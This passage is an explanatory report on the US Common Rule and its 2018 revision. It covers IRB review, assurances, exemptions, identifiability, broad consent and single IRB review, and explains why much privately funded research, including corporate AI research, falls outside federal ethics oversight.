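# The Common Rule of 1991 and its 2018 revision: which research US ethics boards must review, and why most corporate AI research is outside

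## How federal funding and institutional assurances bring research under the rule

Under the Common Rule, officially the US Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects, an institution that wants federal support for research with human subjects must ordinarily submit it to an ethics committee, and the researchers must ordinarily obtain the subjects' informed consent. Fifteen federal departments and agencies published the policy in 1991, each in its own regulations, and a revised version took effect in 2018. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) codifies it in the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR) at 45 CFR part 46, subpart A, and the other agencies use identical wording. Because the rule is a condition on federal support, an organization that pays for its own studies can often carry them out without any federal ethics review.

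### Institutional review boards

HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* sets out the makeup and powers of the ethics committee, which federal regulations call an institutional review board (IRB). A board needs at least five members of varying backgrounds. At least one must have mainly scientific concerns, at least one must have mainly nonscientific concerns, and at least one must have no other tie to the institution, personally or through immediate family. A member with a conflicting interest in a project may give the board information about it but may not otherwise take part in the review. The board may invite outside specialists to help, but they cannot vote.

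An IRB can approve a study, require changes to it or reject it. It usually decides at a meeting, by a majority of the members present, who must include at least one nonscientist. For listed kinds of research that carry no more than minimal risk, the chair or an experienced member may act alone, but only the full board can reject a study. The board must give its reasons for a rejection in writing and let the investigator respond. It may also observe the consent process and suspend a study that departs from its requirements.

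Before approving a study, the board must find that the researchers have minimized the risks to subjects, that those risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and knowledge, and that the selection of subjects is equitable. It also checks the arrangements for consent, safety monitoring and privacy. Under the rule, the board should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy, so its review leaves out how the findings may later affect people outside the study.

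Most IRBs belong to universities. Others belong to hospitals, government agencies or private organizations, and some are independent businesses that review studies for a fee. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) that independent boards reviewed 25 percent of investigational drug research in 2012 and 48 percent in 2021.

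### From the National Research Act to the 2018 revision

The legal requirement for IRBs dates from the National Research Act of 1974, which Congress passed after the Tuskegee syphilis study was exposed. The US Public Health Service began the study in 1932 with the Tuskegee Institute, enrolling hundreds of African American men, some with syphilis and some without. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but according to GAO, the men with syphilis were not offered it until an Associated Press article described their mistreatment in 1972.

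The 1974 act required applicants for federal health research money to set up an IRB if their projects involved human subjects. It also created a national commission to identify ethical principles for such research. The commission's final report, the Belmont Report of 1979, named respect for persons, beneficence and justice. In practice, these correspond to obtaining informed consent, weighing risks against benefits, and selecting subjects fairly. HHS rewrote its regulations in 1981 based on the report, and the participating agencies published the common text on June 18, 1991.

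The revision of the Common Rule began in July 2011, when HHS asked for ideas. In September 2015, HHS and 15 other departments and agencies published a formal proposal, which drew more than 2,100 public comments. The final rule, *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), appeared in the Federal Register on January 19, 2017. Its preamble cites the growth of large electronic datasets among the reasons for change and states that the risks of much current research come from the disclosure of information rather than from physical procedures. The agencies later moved the effective date from January 19 to July 19, 2018, with general compliance required from January 21, 2019. Studies that an IRB approved before then stay under the older text unless the institution chooses to move them to the new one. A requirement that multi-site studies use a single IRB took effect on January 20,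 2020.

The number of agencies has grown slowly. A table that HHS last reviewed in August 2026 shows 18 signatories to the revised rule. The Central Intelligence Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also follow it under an executive order, bringing the total to 20. The Department of Labor joined when the rule was revised. AmeriCorps, the federal national service agency, adopted the rule effective November 29, 2024, according to the Federal Register's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2024). The Justice Department is the only original signatory that has not signed the revised rule, though HHS still lists it as intending to. Research that the department supports remains under the pre-2018 text, according to Columbia University's *Human Subjects Research Regulations*.

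### A condition on federal support

Apart from exempt categories, Section 101(a) applies the Common Rule to every human subjects study "conducted, supported, or otherwise subject to regulation" by a federal department or agency. For research that is "otherwise subject to regulation", the agency must also have taken "appropriate administrative action" to apply the policy to it, so a firm does not come under the rule merely because a federal agency regulates its business. Agency heads make the final decision on whether an activity falls under the policy, and they may waive parts of it. Since the revision, they must use both powers consistently with the Belmont Report.

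For HHS, the statutory basis is section 491 of the Public Health Service Act, 42 U.S.C. 289. It directs the Secretary of HHS to require an assurance from every entity that applies for a grant, contract or cooperative agreement for biomedical or behavioral research on human subjects that it has established an IRB. But the statute describes the board's work more broadly than the funded project, as reviewing human subjects research "conducted at or supported by such entity" (as quoted in Meyer 2020, *There Oughta Be a Law*).

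That wording lends some support to the agencies' position in the 2017 preamble. They accepted that they had no statutory authority to apply the rule directly to all human subjects research in the United States, but maintained that they could make wider protection a condition of funding. An institution taking federal money for some human subjects research would then have to protect the subjects of all its studies. A few commenters doubted that the act went so far. Others argued that it gave no power over research in the humanities and social sciences, an objection the agencies rejected, as they had in 1981 and 1991.

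### How an assurance works

An assurance is an institution's written promise to follow the rule. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which administers the rule for HHS, accepts only one kind, the Federalwide Assurance, and the other Common Rule agencies may rely on it too. Each assurance covers the whole institution rather than a particular project and lasts five years. The signer must have authority to bind the institution and, according to HHS, is usually at the level of president, chief executive or chancellor. OHRP's *Federalwide Assurance (FWA) Form Supporting Statement* counted 12,533 active assurances on February 27, 2025.

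Suppose a university applies to the National Institutes of Health for a grant to test a counseling program on patients. If the study is not exempt, four things have to happen:

1. The university promises. It must hold an assurance because it is "engaged" in the research: its employees or agents will interact with subjects to get data, obtain identifiable private information about them or obtain their consent. An institution that receives a direct HHS award for such research generally counts as engaged even if another institution's staff do all the work with subjects.
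2. An IRB reviews the study and approves it, with or without changes. The university may use another organization's board, provided that the two document who is responsible for what. The board must have registered with OHRP.
3. The university certifies to the funding agency that an IRB has reviewed and approved the study.
4. The agency supports the research. Under section 103 it may do so only if the assurance and any required certification are in place, and the research may not start before the agency has received the certification.

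A private company that accepts the same grant must take the same steps, because the rule defines an institution as any public or private entity. A university that pays for the same counseling study from its own endowment has no federal duty to obtain approval or certify it to an agency.

### Breach and inspection

Institutions with assurances must have procedures for promptly reporting serious or continuing noncompliance, unanticipated problems that put people at risk, and any suspension of IRB approval. When OHRP finds a breach, it can require corrective action, attach conditions to the assurance or suspend it. Suspension is a heavy penalty for a research university, because the university needs a current assurance to receive federal support for any of its nonexempt human subjects research. OHRP can also recommend that HHS bar an institution or an investigator from federal awards. Until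 the revision, OHRP acted against the institution engaged in the research even when an outside board had made the mistake. The revised rule lets agencies act directly against the board.

Federal offices seldom inspect IRBs. GAO counted about 2,300 IRBs in the United States, run by about 1,800 organizations, and reported that OHRP aimed to conduct three or four routine inspections a year. From fiscal year 2010 through 2021, OHRP completed 88 inspections, 59 of them in response to allegations or other specific concerns. In a typical year it inspected less than 1 percent of the IRBs it oversees. OHRP officials replied that their inspections are thorough, with a team of eight to ten people who examine 30 to 50 studies, attend board meetings and review the institution's whole system of protection. GAO recommended that the adequacy of the number of inspections be assessed annually. The recommendation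 was still open in December 2025, when HHS said that staff cuts would affect progress.

An inspection can end without a penalty, as happened with a trial called SUPPORT. Between 2004 and 2009, the trial's 22 US sites randomly assigned premature infants to higher or lower levels of blood oxygen, both within professional guidelines. The investigators wanted to know which level better prevented an eye disorder that can cause blindness. Infants in the lower-oxygen group had less eye disease, but more of them died. OHRP began inspecting the lead site, the University of Alabama at Birmingham, in 2011. Two years later it found that the consent forms had left out reasonably foreseeable risks, including the higher risk of death. It then put its compliance actions on hold while it developed guidance on what "reasonably foreseeable" means. That guidance was still unfinished in January 2023, according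 to GAO.

Inspections also check compliance more readily than whether subjects are protected. GAO found that neither OHRP nor the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had assessed how well IRBs protect subjects, partly because no validated measure existed. Registration is a weak safeguard too, since GAO investigators registered a fictitious IRB with OHRP in an undercover test the agency reported in 2009.

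### Extension by choice, and the end of the checkbox

For decades, the Common Rule covered more research than the federal government funded, because institutions extended it themselves. By checking a box on the assurance form, a US institution could elect to apply the rule to all its nonexempt human subjects research, whoever paid for it (Kelly 2024, *The Implications of “checking the box” on Your Federalwide Assurance*). This gave OHRP the authority to investigate the institution's studies even if they had no HHS funding. Historically, between 74 and 90 percent of institutions checked the box, according to a figure that Meyer repeats from her own earlier work.

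That option no longer exists. The agencies announced in the 2017 preamble that they would remove it, but OHRP waited several years, partly to let institutions consult their state legislatures. Some states have their own rules for research that federal rules do not reach. One commenter said that once a university in Virginia stops extending its assurance, its privately funded studies may fall under state law instead. OHRP updated the assurance in March 2026, and its *FWA Form to 2029* has no box for extending it. The assurance now covers only research that a Common Rule agency conducts or supports.

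Institutions may still require IRB review of everything by internal policy, and commenters on the 2015 proposal said that almost all did. A researcher at such a university may notice no difference. But OHRP has confirmed that it will not oversee research that comes under the rule only through such a policy.

### The dropped proposal on clinical trials

In 2015 the agencies proposed to make part of this wider reach compulsory. The rule would have covered every clinical trial, whatever its funding, that the FDA did not already regulate and that took place at a US institution receiving federal support for other nonexempt human subjects research. The agencies aimed to bring some federal oversight to risky studies that had none.

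About 70 comments addressed the idea, and a slim majority opposed it. Universities and medical centers were mostly against it, while professional associations and advocacy groups were mostly in favor. Opponents pointed out that the institutions in question already sent such trials to an IRB, so the change would add paperwork but little protection. Some argued that the real gap was in facilities with no federal funding, which the proposal would not cover and only Congress could reach. Some also feared that small organizations would turn down federal grants to stay outside the rule.

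The most damaging objection was that the extension defined clinical trials too broadly. The definition covered any study that assigned people to an intervention and measured a biomedical or behavioral health outcome, so it would have included minimal-risk student projects and hospital quality-improvement work. According to the Federal Register, the agencies considered limiting the extension to trials of more than minimal risk, but decided that assessing which trials met that threshold would itself burden many more activities than the rule was meant to cover. They dropped the proposal, saying it needed "further deliberation".

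In the same passage, the agencies confirmed the plan to remove the checkbox, arguing that an optional extension would not make protection more consistent. This is a weak reason, since removing the option does not make protection more consistent either. The revision ended the voluntary extension without adding a compulsory one, which left OHRP with authority over less research than before.

### The FDA's separate rules

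The proposal left out trials under FDA regulation because the FDA's own human subjects regulations, at 21 CFR parts 50 and 56, already cover them. These regulations apply to clinical investigations of products the FDA regulates, such as drugs, biological products and medical devices, regardless of who pays for the study. A drug company that tests a new compound with only its own money needs IRB approval and, with limited exceptions, informed consent, just as a university with a federal grant does. Such a company does not have to file an assurance if it conducts only FDA-regulated research.

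The FDA's rules and the Common Rule overlap heavily, and 58 percent of the IRBs in GAO's count reviewed studies under both. Because the rules differ in places, HHS does not count the FDA as a Common Rule agency, even though the FDA is part of HHS. For instance, the FDA requires a new review at least once a year even for studies that went through the expedited procedure, a requirement the revised Common Rule generally dropped. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 directs the FDA to harmonize its rules with the Common Rule as far as other law allows, and in September 2022 the agency proposed two rules to do so.

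The FDA also inspects IRBs far more often than OHRP does. It completed 1,599 inspections from fiscal year 2010 through 2021, an average of 133 a year, and 4 percent of them led to its most serious finding. After such a finding, it can withhold approval of new studies, stop a study from enrolling new subjects or disqualify the board.

### Covered actors and covered activities

Whether the Common Rule applies to a study depends partly on who conducts it. Meyer distinguishes covered actors from covered activities, and the rule applies only when a covered actor carries out a covered activity. A university with a federal grant is a covered actor, but some of its staff's work, such as routine quality improvement, may not be a covered activity. A self-funded startup is not a covered actor, so the rule does not apply even if it runs the kind of experiment that IRBs routinely review.

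Meyer argues that the gap between regulated and unregulated research is smaller than people expect. Many organizations outside the rule obtain ethics review anyway, including companies such as 23andMe that send some studies to independent IRBs. Much research under the rule is exempt from most of its requirements, and subjects get less protection than they might suppose. For example, the rule does not require anyone to compensate people injured in a study, only that researchers disclose whether compensation or treatment is available when consent is required.

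GAO's inspection figures support her point about the limits of federal enforcement. The comparison is less persuasive where review is voluntary, because an organization that sets up its own review can narrow, ignore or abolish it, and OHRP cannot intervene. Since March 2026, the same has been true of universities that apply the rule to their privately funded research.

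## How a project is sorted: research, human subjects and exemptions

A federally supported project faces up to four questions. The first two are whether it is research and whether it involves a human subject. If either answer is no, the Common Rule requires nothing further. If both are yes, someone must decide the third question, whether an exemption applies. Research that no exemption covers goes to an IRB, and the fourth question is whether one or more experienced reviewers or the full board will review it.

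### Research

The rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Development, testing and evaluation can be part of such an investigation. The 2018 revision kept this wording from 1991. Because of the word "designed", the purpose of the work matters more than its results. An experiment that finds nothing is still research. Even with good data, a university library that surveys its users only to set its own opening hours is probably not doing research.

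The rule does not define "generalizable knowledge". The agencies gave some idea of its meaning when they discussed ethnography, in which researchers observe and interview people to learn about their customs and beliefs. According to the Federal Register, such studies are research because their findings apply to a whole community, not just to the people who supplied the information. A program can include research even if it is officially labeled a service program.

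The revision lists four excluded activities, which it deems not to be research:

- scholarship and journalism that focus directly on specific individuals, such as biography, oral history and legal research
- public health surveillance that a public health authority conducts, orders or authorizes, so far as the authority needs it to detect or investigate outbreaks and other threats to health
- collection and analysis of information by or for a criminal justice agency, under a law or court order and solely for criminal justice purposes
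- authorized operations in support of intelligence, defense, homeland security or other national security missions

Whether scholarship falls outside the rule depends on its focus, not its academic field. A biographer may set out to show that someone does not deserve a good reputation. The agencies reasoned that the biographer's duty is to be accurate, not necessarily to protect the person from scrutiny. But an anthropologist who interviews villagers to describe the village remains under the rule.

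Surveillance is harder to separate from research, because epidemiologists use the same techniques for both. Tracking where influenza is spreading is surveillance, but exploring whether diet or genes contribute to a chronic disease is research, even when a federal health agency does it. A few commenters feared that the exclusion could let another Tuskegee study avoid review. The agencies answered that such a study could never count as surveillance, because the Tuskegee researchers had intervened in the men's lives by giving them substandard treatment and trying to keep them from effective treatment.

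The criminal justice exclusion covers work such as the Federal Bureau of Investigation's standards for processing suspects' DNA, but not studies of why people commit crimes. About 60 comments addressed this exclusion or the one for national security, and most opposed them. Several commenters cited a 1997 memorandum in which President Clinton called for stronger protections in classified research. The agencies replied that the memorandum concerned research, and that these operations had never counted as research. Outsiders can do little to check this, because each agency decides for itself which of its national security operations qualify.

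The 2015 proposal would have excluded 11 categories of activity. The agencies kept four as the excluded activities above, turned another four into exemptions or parts of exemptions, and dropped three: certain quality-improvement work, internal program improvement, and research on unidentified biological samples to learn something the donor already knew, such as a diagnosis.

The quality-improvement exclusion failed partly because it covered only the introduction of an "accepted practice". Hospitals feared that IRBs would then treat all other quality-improvement work as research. One hospital cited its tests of pop-up alerts in its medical records system, for which no accepted practice existed. A patient advocacy group worried instead that researchers would relabel their studies as quality improvement to avoid the rule. The agencies concluded that only some of this work deserves the rule's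 protections, and left institutions to apply the general definition of research case by case.

### Human subjects

A human subject is a living individual about whom an investigator obtains information in one of two ways. The table compares the 1991 wording, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), with the wording in force since 2018.

| | 1991 wording | 2018 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Through contact | The investigator obtains "data through intervention or interaction with the individual" | The investigator obtains "information or biospecimens" in this way and "uses, studies, or analyzes" them |
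| Through records or samples | The investigator obtains "identifiable private information" | The investigator "obtains, uses, studies, analyzes, or generates" identifiable private information or identifiable biospecimens |

Biospecimens are materials from the body, such as blood and tissue. An intervention can be a physical procedure, such as drawing blood, or a change researchers make to a person's surroundings for the study. Interaction means communication or personal contact. When researchers interact with a person, the information they collect need not be private or identifiable, so even an anonymous questionnaire can involve human subjects.

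The words "about whom" narrow the definition. A researcher who asks a school's technology manager how many laptops the school owns interacts with the manager but learns about the school. If the researcher asks how the manager feels about the job, the manager becomes a human subject.

If researchers have no contact with a person, that person counts as a human subject only if the information the researchers use is both private and identifiable. Private information includes information about behavior in a setting where people can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording them. It also includes information that people give for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect will not be made public, such as a medical record.

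The agencies said the added verbs clarified how they already read the rule. "Uses", "studies" and "analyzes" make clear that research on identifiable records a university already holds counts. "Generates" covers an investigator who starts with unidentified material and produces information that identifies someone. The investigator must actually apply the identifying technique, not just have the means to do so.

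A much larger change in the 2015 proposal would have made every donor of a biospecimen a human subject, even if the researcher did not know whose sample it was. Almost half of all commenters addressed this change, and 80 percent of those opposed it. Many expected hospitals to stop supplying leftover tissue rather than pay to obtain and track consent. Patients with desmoid tumors, which are rare and sometimes life-threatening, feared losing the few samples available for study. The agencies dropped the change in response, so research on unidentified samples remains outside the rule.

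### Identifiability

Private information is identifiable if the investigator knows or can "readily" find out whose it is, or if the person's identity is attached to it. The same file can therefore be identifiable to the hospital that created it but not to a university that receives a copy without names.

*Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data* (Jwa, Koyejo and Poldrack, 2024) points out that the rule does not define "readily" and that individual IRBs interpret it. The federal health privacy rules, known as HIPAA, are more specific and list 18 kinds of identifier that an organization can remove to make a record count as deidentified. In 2015 the agencies also asked whether to adopt the broader federal concept of "personally identifiable information", which covers details that someone could link to a person by combining them with other data. Only about 40 comments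 addressed the definition, and the largest group preferred to keep the existing one.

OHRP's *Coded Private Information or Biospecimens Used in Research* (2018) is the working guidance on coded data, in which a number or symbol replaces each name. Coded data can fall outside the rule if the researchers cannot readily learn the subjects' identities, for instance because whoever holds the key to the code has agreed never to release it to them. The data must also not come from contact with people for the current study, so researchers who interview people for a study cannot take it outside the rule by deleting their names.

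Meeder and Doerr (2025) argue in *Our Theater of Anonymity* that removing names no longer protects people, because almost all data can be reidentified. Health records, wearable device data and online activity form patterns unique to each person, which someone can match to public data using modern machine learning. In their view, ethics boards that judge risk by whether data includes names are performing a "theater of anonymity". They want researchers to consult the communities whose data they use, partly because a study can harm a group without identifying any of its members. They do not call for more individual consent, which they consider impractical for very large datasets.

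Jwa and colleagues offer evidence that reidentification can be harder than an earlier test suggested. In that test, researchers removed the faces from brain scans of 157 people and filled in an average face, and software could still match up to 38 percent of the scans to photographs of their subjects. When Jwa and colleagues simulated the same attack on larger groups, the success rate fell to 8.6 percent in a pool of 6,500 people and to 0.6 percent in a pool of 865,000, roughly the number of adults aged 20 to 49 in the Pittsburgh area. They concluded that subjects' identities are not "readily" ascertainable from scans without faces.

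The simulation covers only one kind of data and one method of attack, so it does not resolve Meeder and Doerr's concern about combining many sources. But their essay does not measure how often such attacks succeed. The two papers' positions are also closer than their conclusions suggest, because Jwa and colleagues describe the Common Rule's standard as relatively lenient. A dataset can satisfy the rule even if someone with enough skill and motivation could reidentify the people in it.

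The revision addresses this problem by requiring the agencies to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" within one year and at least every four years after that, in consultation with experts in data matching and reidentification. On the same schedule, they must assess which analytic techniques produce identifiable information and publish a list of them after public comment. The agencies expected whole genome sequencing to be among the first techniques they considered.

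At least two rounds have come due, but it is unclear whether the agencies have completed any. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (updated April 2026) describes the re-examination duty and the concern that AI makes reidentification easier, but reports no completed re-examination, new interpretation or list of techniques.

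### The eight exemptions

Exempt research is still research with human subjects, but the rule frees it from most requirements, including the usual IRB review and informed consent. A study is exempt only if everything it does with human subjects fits one or more of the listed categories. The 1991 rule had six categories, and the revised rule has eight.

| 2018 exemption | Change from 1991 |
|---|---|
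| 1. Normal educational practices in established educational settings | Now requires that the study be unlikely to harm students' learning of required content or the assessment of teachers |
| 2. Educational tests, surveys, interviews and observation of public behavior | Now extends to sensitive answers recorded with names, after limited IRB review |
| 3. Benign behavioral interventions with adults | New; the old third category, for research on public officials and research under certain confidentiality statutes, is gone |
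| 4. Secondary research that does not require consent | No longer limited to data that already exist; adds routes for HIPAA-regulated and federal data |
| 5. Studies of federal benefit and service programs | The agency must now list each project publicly before it starts |
| 6. Taste tests and food quality studies | Largely unchanged |
| 7. Storage of identifiable material under broad consent | New |
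| 8. Secondary research under broad consent | New |

A survey or interview study qualifies for exemption 2 if researchers record the answers so that nobody can readily tell who gave them. It also qualifies if they record names but disclosing the answers would not reasonably expose subjects to legal liability or damage their finances, employment, education or reputation. If neither condition holds, the study can still qualify after an IRB checks its privacy protections.

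All three conditions concern what might happen if the answers were disclosed, not the distress a question might cause, so an anonymous survey of adults about a painful subject can be exempt. Some commenters objected that surveys are not always low-risk. Many research universities also reported that investigators struggle to judge whether a disclosure could expose someone to legal liability.

Exemption 3, unlike Exemption 2, allows researchers to intervene if the intervention is brief, harmless, painless and not physically invasive. It must also be unlikely to have a significant lasting effect, and the researchers must have no reason to think that subjects will find it offensive or embarrassing. Examples in the rule include playing an online game, solving puzzles amid noise and dividing a small sum of money with someone else. The subjects must be adults who agree in advance, and the study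 must meet one of the same three conditions on recording and disclosure. Researchers may deceive subjects about the purpose of the study only if the subjects agree beforehand to be misled or kept unaware.

Exemption 4 covers secondary research, meaning research on information or biospecimens that someone first collected for another purpose. It offers four routes:

- The material is publicly available.
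- The researchers see identifiable material but record what they need without identifiers, do not contact the subjects and do not reidentify them.
- The researchers use health information in ways that HIPAA already regulates.
- A federal agency, or someone acting for it, studies information that the government collected for other purposes, under specified federal privacy laws.

Meeder and Doerr report that when the exemption covered only existing data, IRBs sent many studies of medical records through expedited review because the researchers wanted to include future records. Now that that limit has been removed, IRBs treat such studies as exempt, so the studies receive less scrutiny and the rule does not require consent.

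Children and prisoners get extra protection under other parts of the HHS regulations. Surveys and interviews of children do not qualify for exemption 2, although educational tests and some observation of public behavior do. In 1991 no exemption applied to research involving prisoners. Now a study aimed at a broader population can remain exempt if it includes prisoners only incidentally, such as when a participant goes to jail partway through.

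### Limited IRB review and exemption decisions

Limited IRB review is a narrow check that some studies must pass to become exempt. For surveys and benign interventions, the IRB asks only whether the study adequately protects privacy and keeps the data confidential. It does not weigh the study's risks against its benefits or examine a consent form. For exemptions 7 and 8, the check also covers broad consent. One experienced reviewer can do the check, and the rule does not require the IRB to review the study again. Columbia University's *The Revised Common Rule* notes that limited review opened exemptions 2 and 3 to some studies that collect sensitive, identifiable data.

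The rule does not specify who decides whether a study is exempt. OHRP has long recommended that investigators not decide this for their own studies, because of the conflict of interest, but otherwise leaves the procedure to each institution. The agency that funds the study has final authority over the decision.

In 2015 the agencies proposed an online tool that would decide whether a study was exempt based on an investigator's answers. An institution could have relied on the result if the answers were accurate. About 280 comments split almost evenly, and a large majority of commenters said they could not properly judge a tool they had not seen. Some expected investigators to shape their answers to get the result they wanted. The agencies shelved the tool and also dropped a plan to make institutions keep records of exemption decisions. As a result, the rule does not guarantee that inspectors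 will have records they could use to find studies wrongly treated as exempt.

### Expedited and full review

Nonexempt research qualifies for expedited review if it is on a list HHS publishes and carries only minimal risk. Risk is minimal when the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. The old rule required the reviewer to find that a listed study met this standard, whereas a listed study now qualifies unless the reviewer determines that it does not. The full board reviews all other nonexempt research, except minor changes to studies it has already approved.

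IRBs have trouble applying the minimal-risk standard, partly because the rule does not explain what counts as ordinary daily life. The agencies proposed a list of activities that IRBs could assume to be minimal risk, and a strong majority of about 100 comments supported it. The agencies left the list out of the final rule to develop it separately.

### A worked example

Suppose a university has a federal grant to study a chatbot that tutors adults in statistics. A company runs the chatbot, and people use it at home. The researchers want to find out which kinds of explanation help adults learn, and they intend their findings to apply beyond this product. The project is therefore research, and it does not resemble any of the four excluded activities.

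In one version of the study, the researchers send an anonymous survey to adult users. They interact with the users and collect information about them, so the users are human subjects. The study is exempt under exemption 2, without limited IRB review, because nobody can readily tell who gave which answer. If the researchers also assigned users to different versions of the chatbot, they would be intervening, and the study would have to qualify under exemption 3 to be exempt. A single short session might qualify, but a semester of tutoring would probably not be "brief", as that exemption requires.

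In another version, the company gives the researchers its existing chat logs with names attached. The researchers have no contact with the users, but the logs are private and identifiable, so the users are again human subjects. If the researchers take notes without names or codes and do not contact or re-identify the users, exemption 4 applies. If they keep the names to compare the chats with later exam results, that exemption does not apply. The study then needs IRB review and the users' consent, unless the IRB waives consent. Expedited review may be enough, since the HHS list includes research on data from other sources. But if users have disclosed illnesses or crimes in the chats, the reviewer may find more than minimal risk and send the study to the full board.

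The researchers might instead read posts about the chatbot on a public forum. Anyone can see the posts, so users can hardly expect them to stay private, and the study does not involve human subjects even if users post under their real names. A forum that admits only approved members would be a harder case. If the researchers joined the discussion to ask questions, they would be interacting with users and would have to check whether an exemption applies.

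Finally, the researchers might buy chat logs from which the company has removed all identifiers. If they cannot readily work out who the users are, the study does not involve human subjects, and the rule requires neither an exemption decision nor IRB review. The logs may be far more intimate than the survey answers, but the rule's definition depends on whether researchers have contact with people or can identify them, not on how sensitive the information is. Deleting the account names may not be enough, because users often mention their employers, towns or relatives in the chats. If the researchers matched the logs to social media profiles and learned who the users were, they would have generated identifiable private information and would be conducting human subjects research without approval.

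## Broad consent and single IRB review: what the 2018 revision added

Medical researchers increasingly use records and samples collected for another purpose. The federal All of Us program, for instance, aims to recruit at least 1 million Americans to contribute biospecimens and health data for unspecified future studies. Under the old Common Rule, if the material was identifiable, an IRB might decide that the original consent form did not adequately describe the new study, according to the Congressional Research Service. The researchers then had to contact the subjects again for consent, obtain a waiver of consent from the IRB, or remove the identifiers.

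The 2018 revision added the option of broad consent, in which a person agrees in advance to future, unspecified research. It also required most federally supported studies at several US sites to use a single IRB. According to the Federal Register, the revision as a whole aimed to protect subjects better and to reduce burden and delay for investigators.

### What broad consent must tell people

An institution may seek broad consent only for storing, maintaining and reusing identifiable information or biospecimens. The material can come from an earlier study or from outside research altogether, so a hospital could ask patients about blood left over from routine tests. Under the text that HHS publishes, the person must ordinarily learn:

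- the foreseeable risks, the expected benefits and how far the records will stay confidential
- that agreeing is voluntary and that they can withdraw without penalty
- the types of research that may follow, in enough detail that a reasonable person would expect the studies actually done
- what material researchers might use, whether the institution might share it, and with what kinds of researchers or institutions
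- how long storage and use may last, which can be indefinitely
- that nobody will tell them about specific studies, some of which they might have refused
- that they may not receive clinically relevant results
- whom to contact with questions or after a research-related harm

Where relevant, the form must also mention whole genome sequencing and say whether donors will share in any commercial profit from their samples.

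Broad consent does not have to describe the purpose and procedures of a particular study, or open with the summary of key information that the revision requires in ordinary consent forms. But it is stricter in that an IRB cannot drop or alter any of its elements, though it can do so for ordinary consent in some minimal-risk research.

The description of future research is hard to write because the people drafting it cannot know what researchers will want to do in ten years. A consent form that mentions studies of heart disease might cover a program that detects heart disease in scans, but probably not a general medical chatbot. The Congressional Research Service lists as an open issue whether current protections are sufficient when researchers use identifiable information to build AI applications.

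### The two exemptions

Two exemptions rest on broad consent. Exemption 7, at section 104(d)(7), covers storing and maintaining identifiable material for possible later research. It requires a limited review, in which an IRB checks that the institution obtained broad consent properly and either documented it or had grounds not to document it. If the institution changes how it stores the material for research purposes, the IRB also checks the privacy protections.

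Exemption 8, at section 104(d)(8), covers the later studies. An IRB must find that each study has adequate privacy protections and falls within what people agreed to. The study plan may not include returning individual results to subjects, although investigators can still do so if a law requires it. Researchers who plan to return results can rely on the broad consent, but their study needs ordinary IRB review.

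### Refusals and the cost of asking

The rule does not require institutions to offer broad consent or to report whether they do, so it produces no count of how many have adopted it. Institutions have a reason to hesitate, because if a person refuses broad consent, no IRB may later waive consent for storing that person's identifiable material or using it in secondary research. A hospital therefore has to record each refusal and keep the record for as long as it holds the material, or an IRB could unknowingly grant a forbidden waiver years later.

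Besides having to track responses, an institution that asks for broad consent loses the option of a consent waiver for anyone who refuses. Suppose a hospital asks 10,000 patients, and 7,000 agree, 1,000 refuse and 2,000 never reply. A researcher later wants to link all their records, with names, to a cancer registry. The researcher can use the records of the 7,000 under exemption 8, but no IRB can waive consent for the 1,000 who refused. Whether an IRB could waive it for the other 2,000 is less clear, because the rule does not specify whether silence counts as refusal.

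If the hospital had asked nobody, an IRB could have waived consent for all 10,000 patients, provided it found that the study posed no more than minimal risk, would not harm the patients' rights or welfare, and could not practicably be done without the waiver or without identifiers. Asking could therefore leave the researcher with fewer patients, even if tracking were free.

The older routes also remain open. A hospital can remove the identifiers, which takes the research outside the rule. When a study collects identifiable material, the ordinary consent form must now state either that researchers may remove the identifiers and reuse the material without asking again, or that they will not reuse it at all. Exemption 4 covers research on health information whose use HIPAA already regulates, although HIPAA generally requires the patient's authorization unless an IRB or privacy board waives it.

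The cost explanation is therefore convincing for medical records, but it is weaker for identifiable biospecimens because the HIPAA route covers only information. A biobank that meets its donors in person and plans many studies using specimens linked to their names may find one broad consent cheaper than repeated waiver applications.

Refusing broad consent may protect people less than they expect. The bar applies only to waivers of consent, and unidentified samples remain outside the rule, so a hospital can still remove a refuser's name from a blood sample and give the sample to researchers.

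### How single IRB review works

Researchers running a study at several sites have often had to submit the same protocol to each site's ethics board. *Requirements and special considerations for drug trials with children across six jurisdictions* (Stewart, Lepola and colleagues, 2025) describes this duplication as a source of cost and delay. Since January 2020, section 114(b) has required US institutions engaged in the same nonexempt, federally supported study to rely on one IRB's approval for the part conducted in the United States. The funding agency names the board, or the lead institution proposes one, subject to the agency's acceptance.

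A study does not need single IRB review if a law, including tribal law, requires more than one board to review it, or if a supporting agency determines and documents that a single IRB is not appropriate in the particular context. The menu on HHS's *NPRM 2015* web page lists two such agency determinations, from November 2019 and October 2020. Institutions whose studies fall outside the requirement may still choose to share a board.

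If a university leads a federally funded trial at 30 hospitals and the funding agency accepts the university's IRB as the single board, each hospital must document how it and that IRB divide their duties. It can do this, for instance, in a written agreement, an institution-wide policy or the research protocol. Many institutions use SMART IRB, a framework for such agreements, to avoid negotiating new terms for every study.

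Each hospital remains responsible for protecting its own subjects and complying with the rule. Its officials can review a study further and decline to take part, but they cannot go ahead with a study that the IRB has not approved. A single IRB therefore removes duplicate approvals but leaves some local work, and a hospital that keeps a long internal review may save little time.

### Approval times

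Stewart and colleagues report that IRB approval in the United States typically takes 30 to 120 days. Their figures come from a questionnaire sent to regulators and pediatric trial networks in 2020 and 2021, with updates in 2024. The US range does not separate single-board reviews from local ones or compare the years before and after the requirement, so it cannot show whether the requirement saved time. It also does not measure cost.

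Their Canadian figures come closer to testing whether central review is faster. Provinces without a centralized process took 10 to 12 weeks on average, while Ontario's centralized stream took less than a month. But Quebec, where institutions can also delegate review to one another, averaged 74 days, about as long as the provinces without a centralized process. The survey did not control for other possible differences between provinces, so at most the figures suggest that central review can be much faster but isn't always.

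### Distance from local conditions

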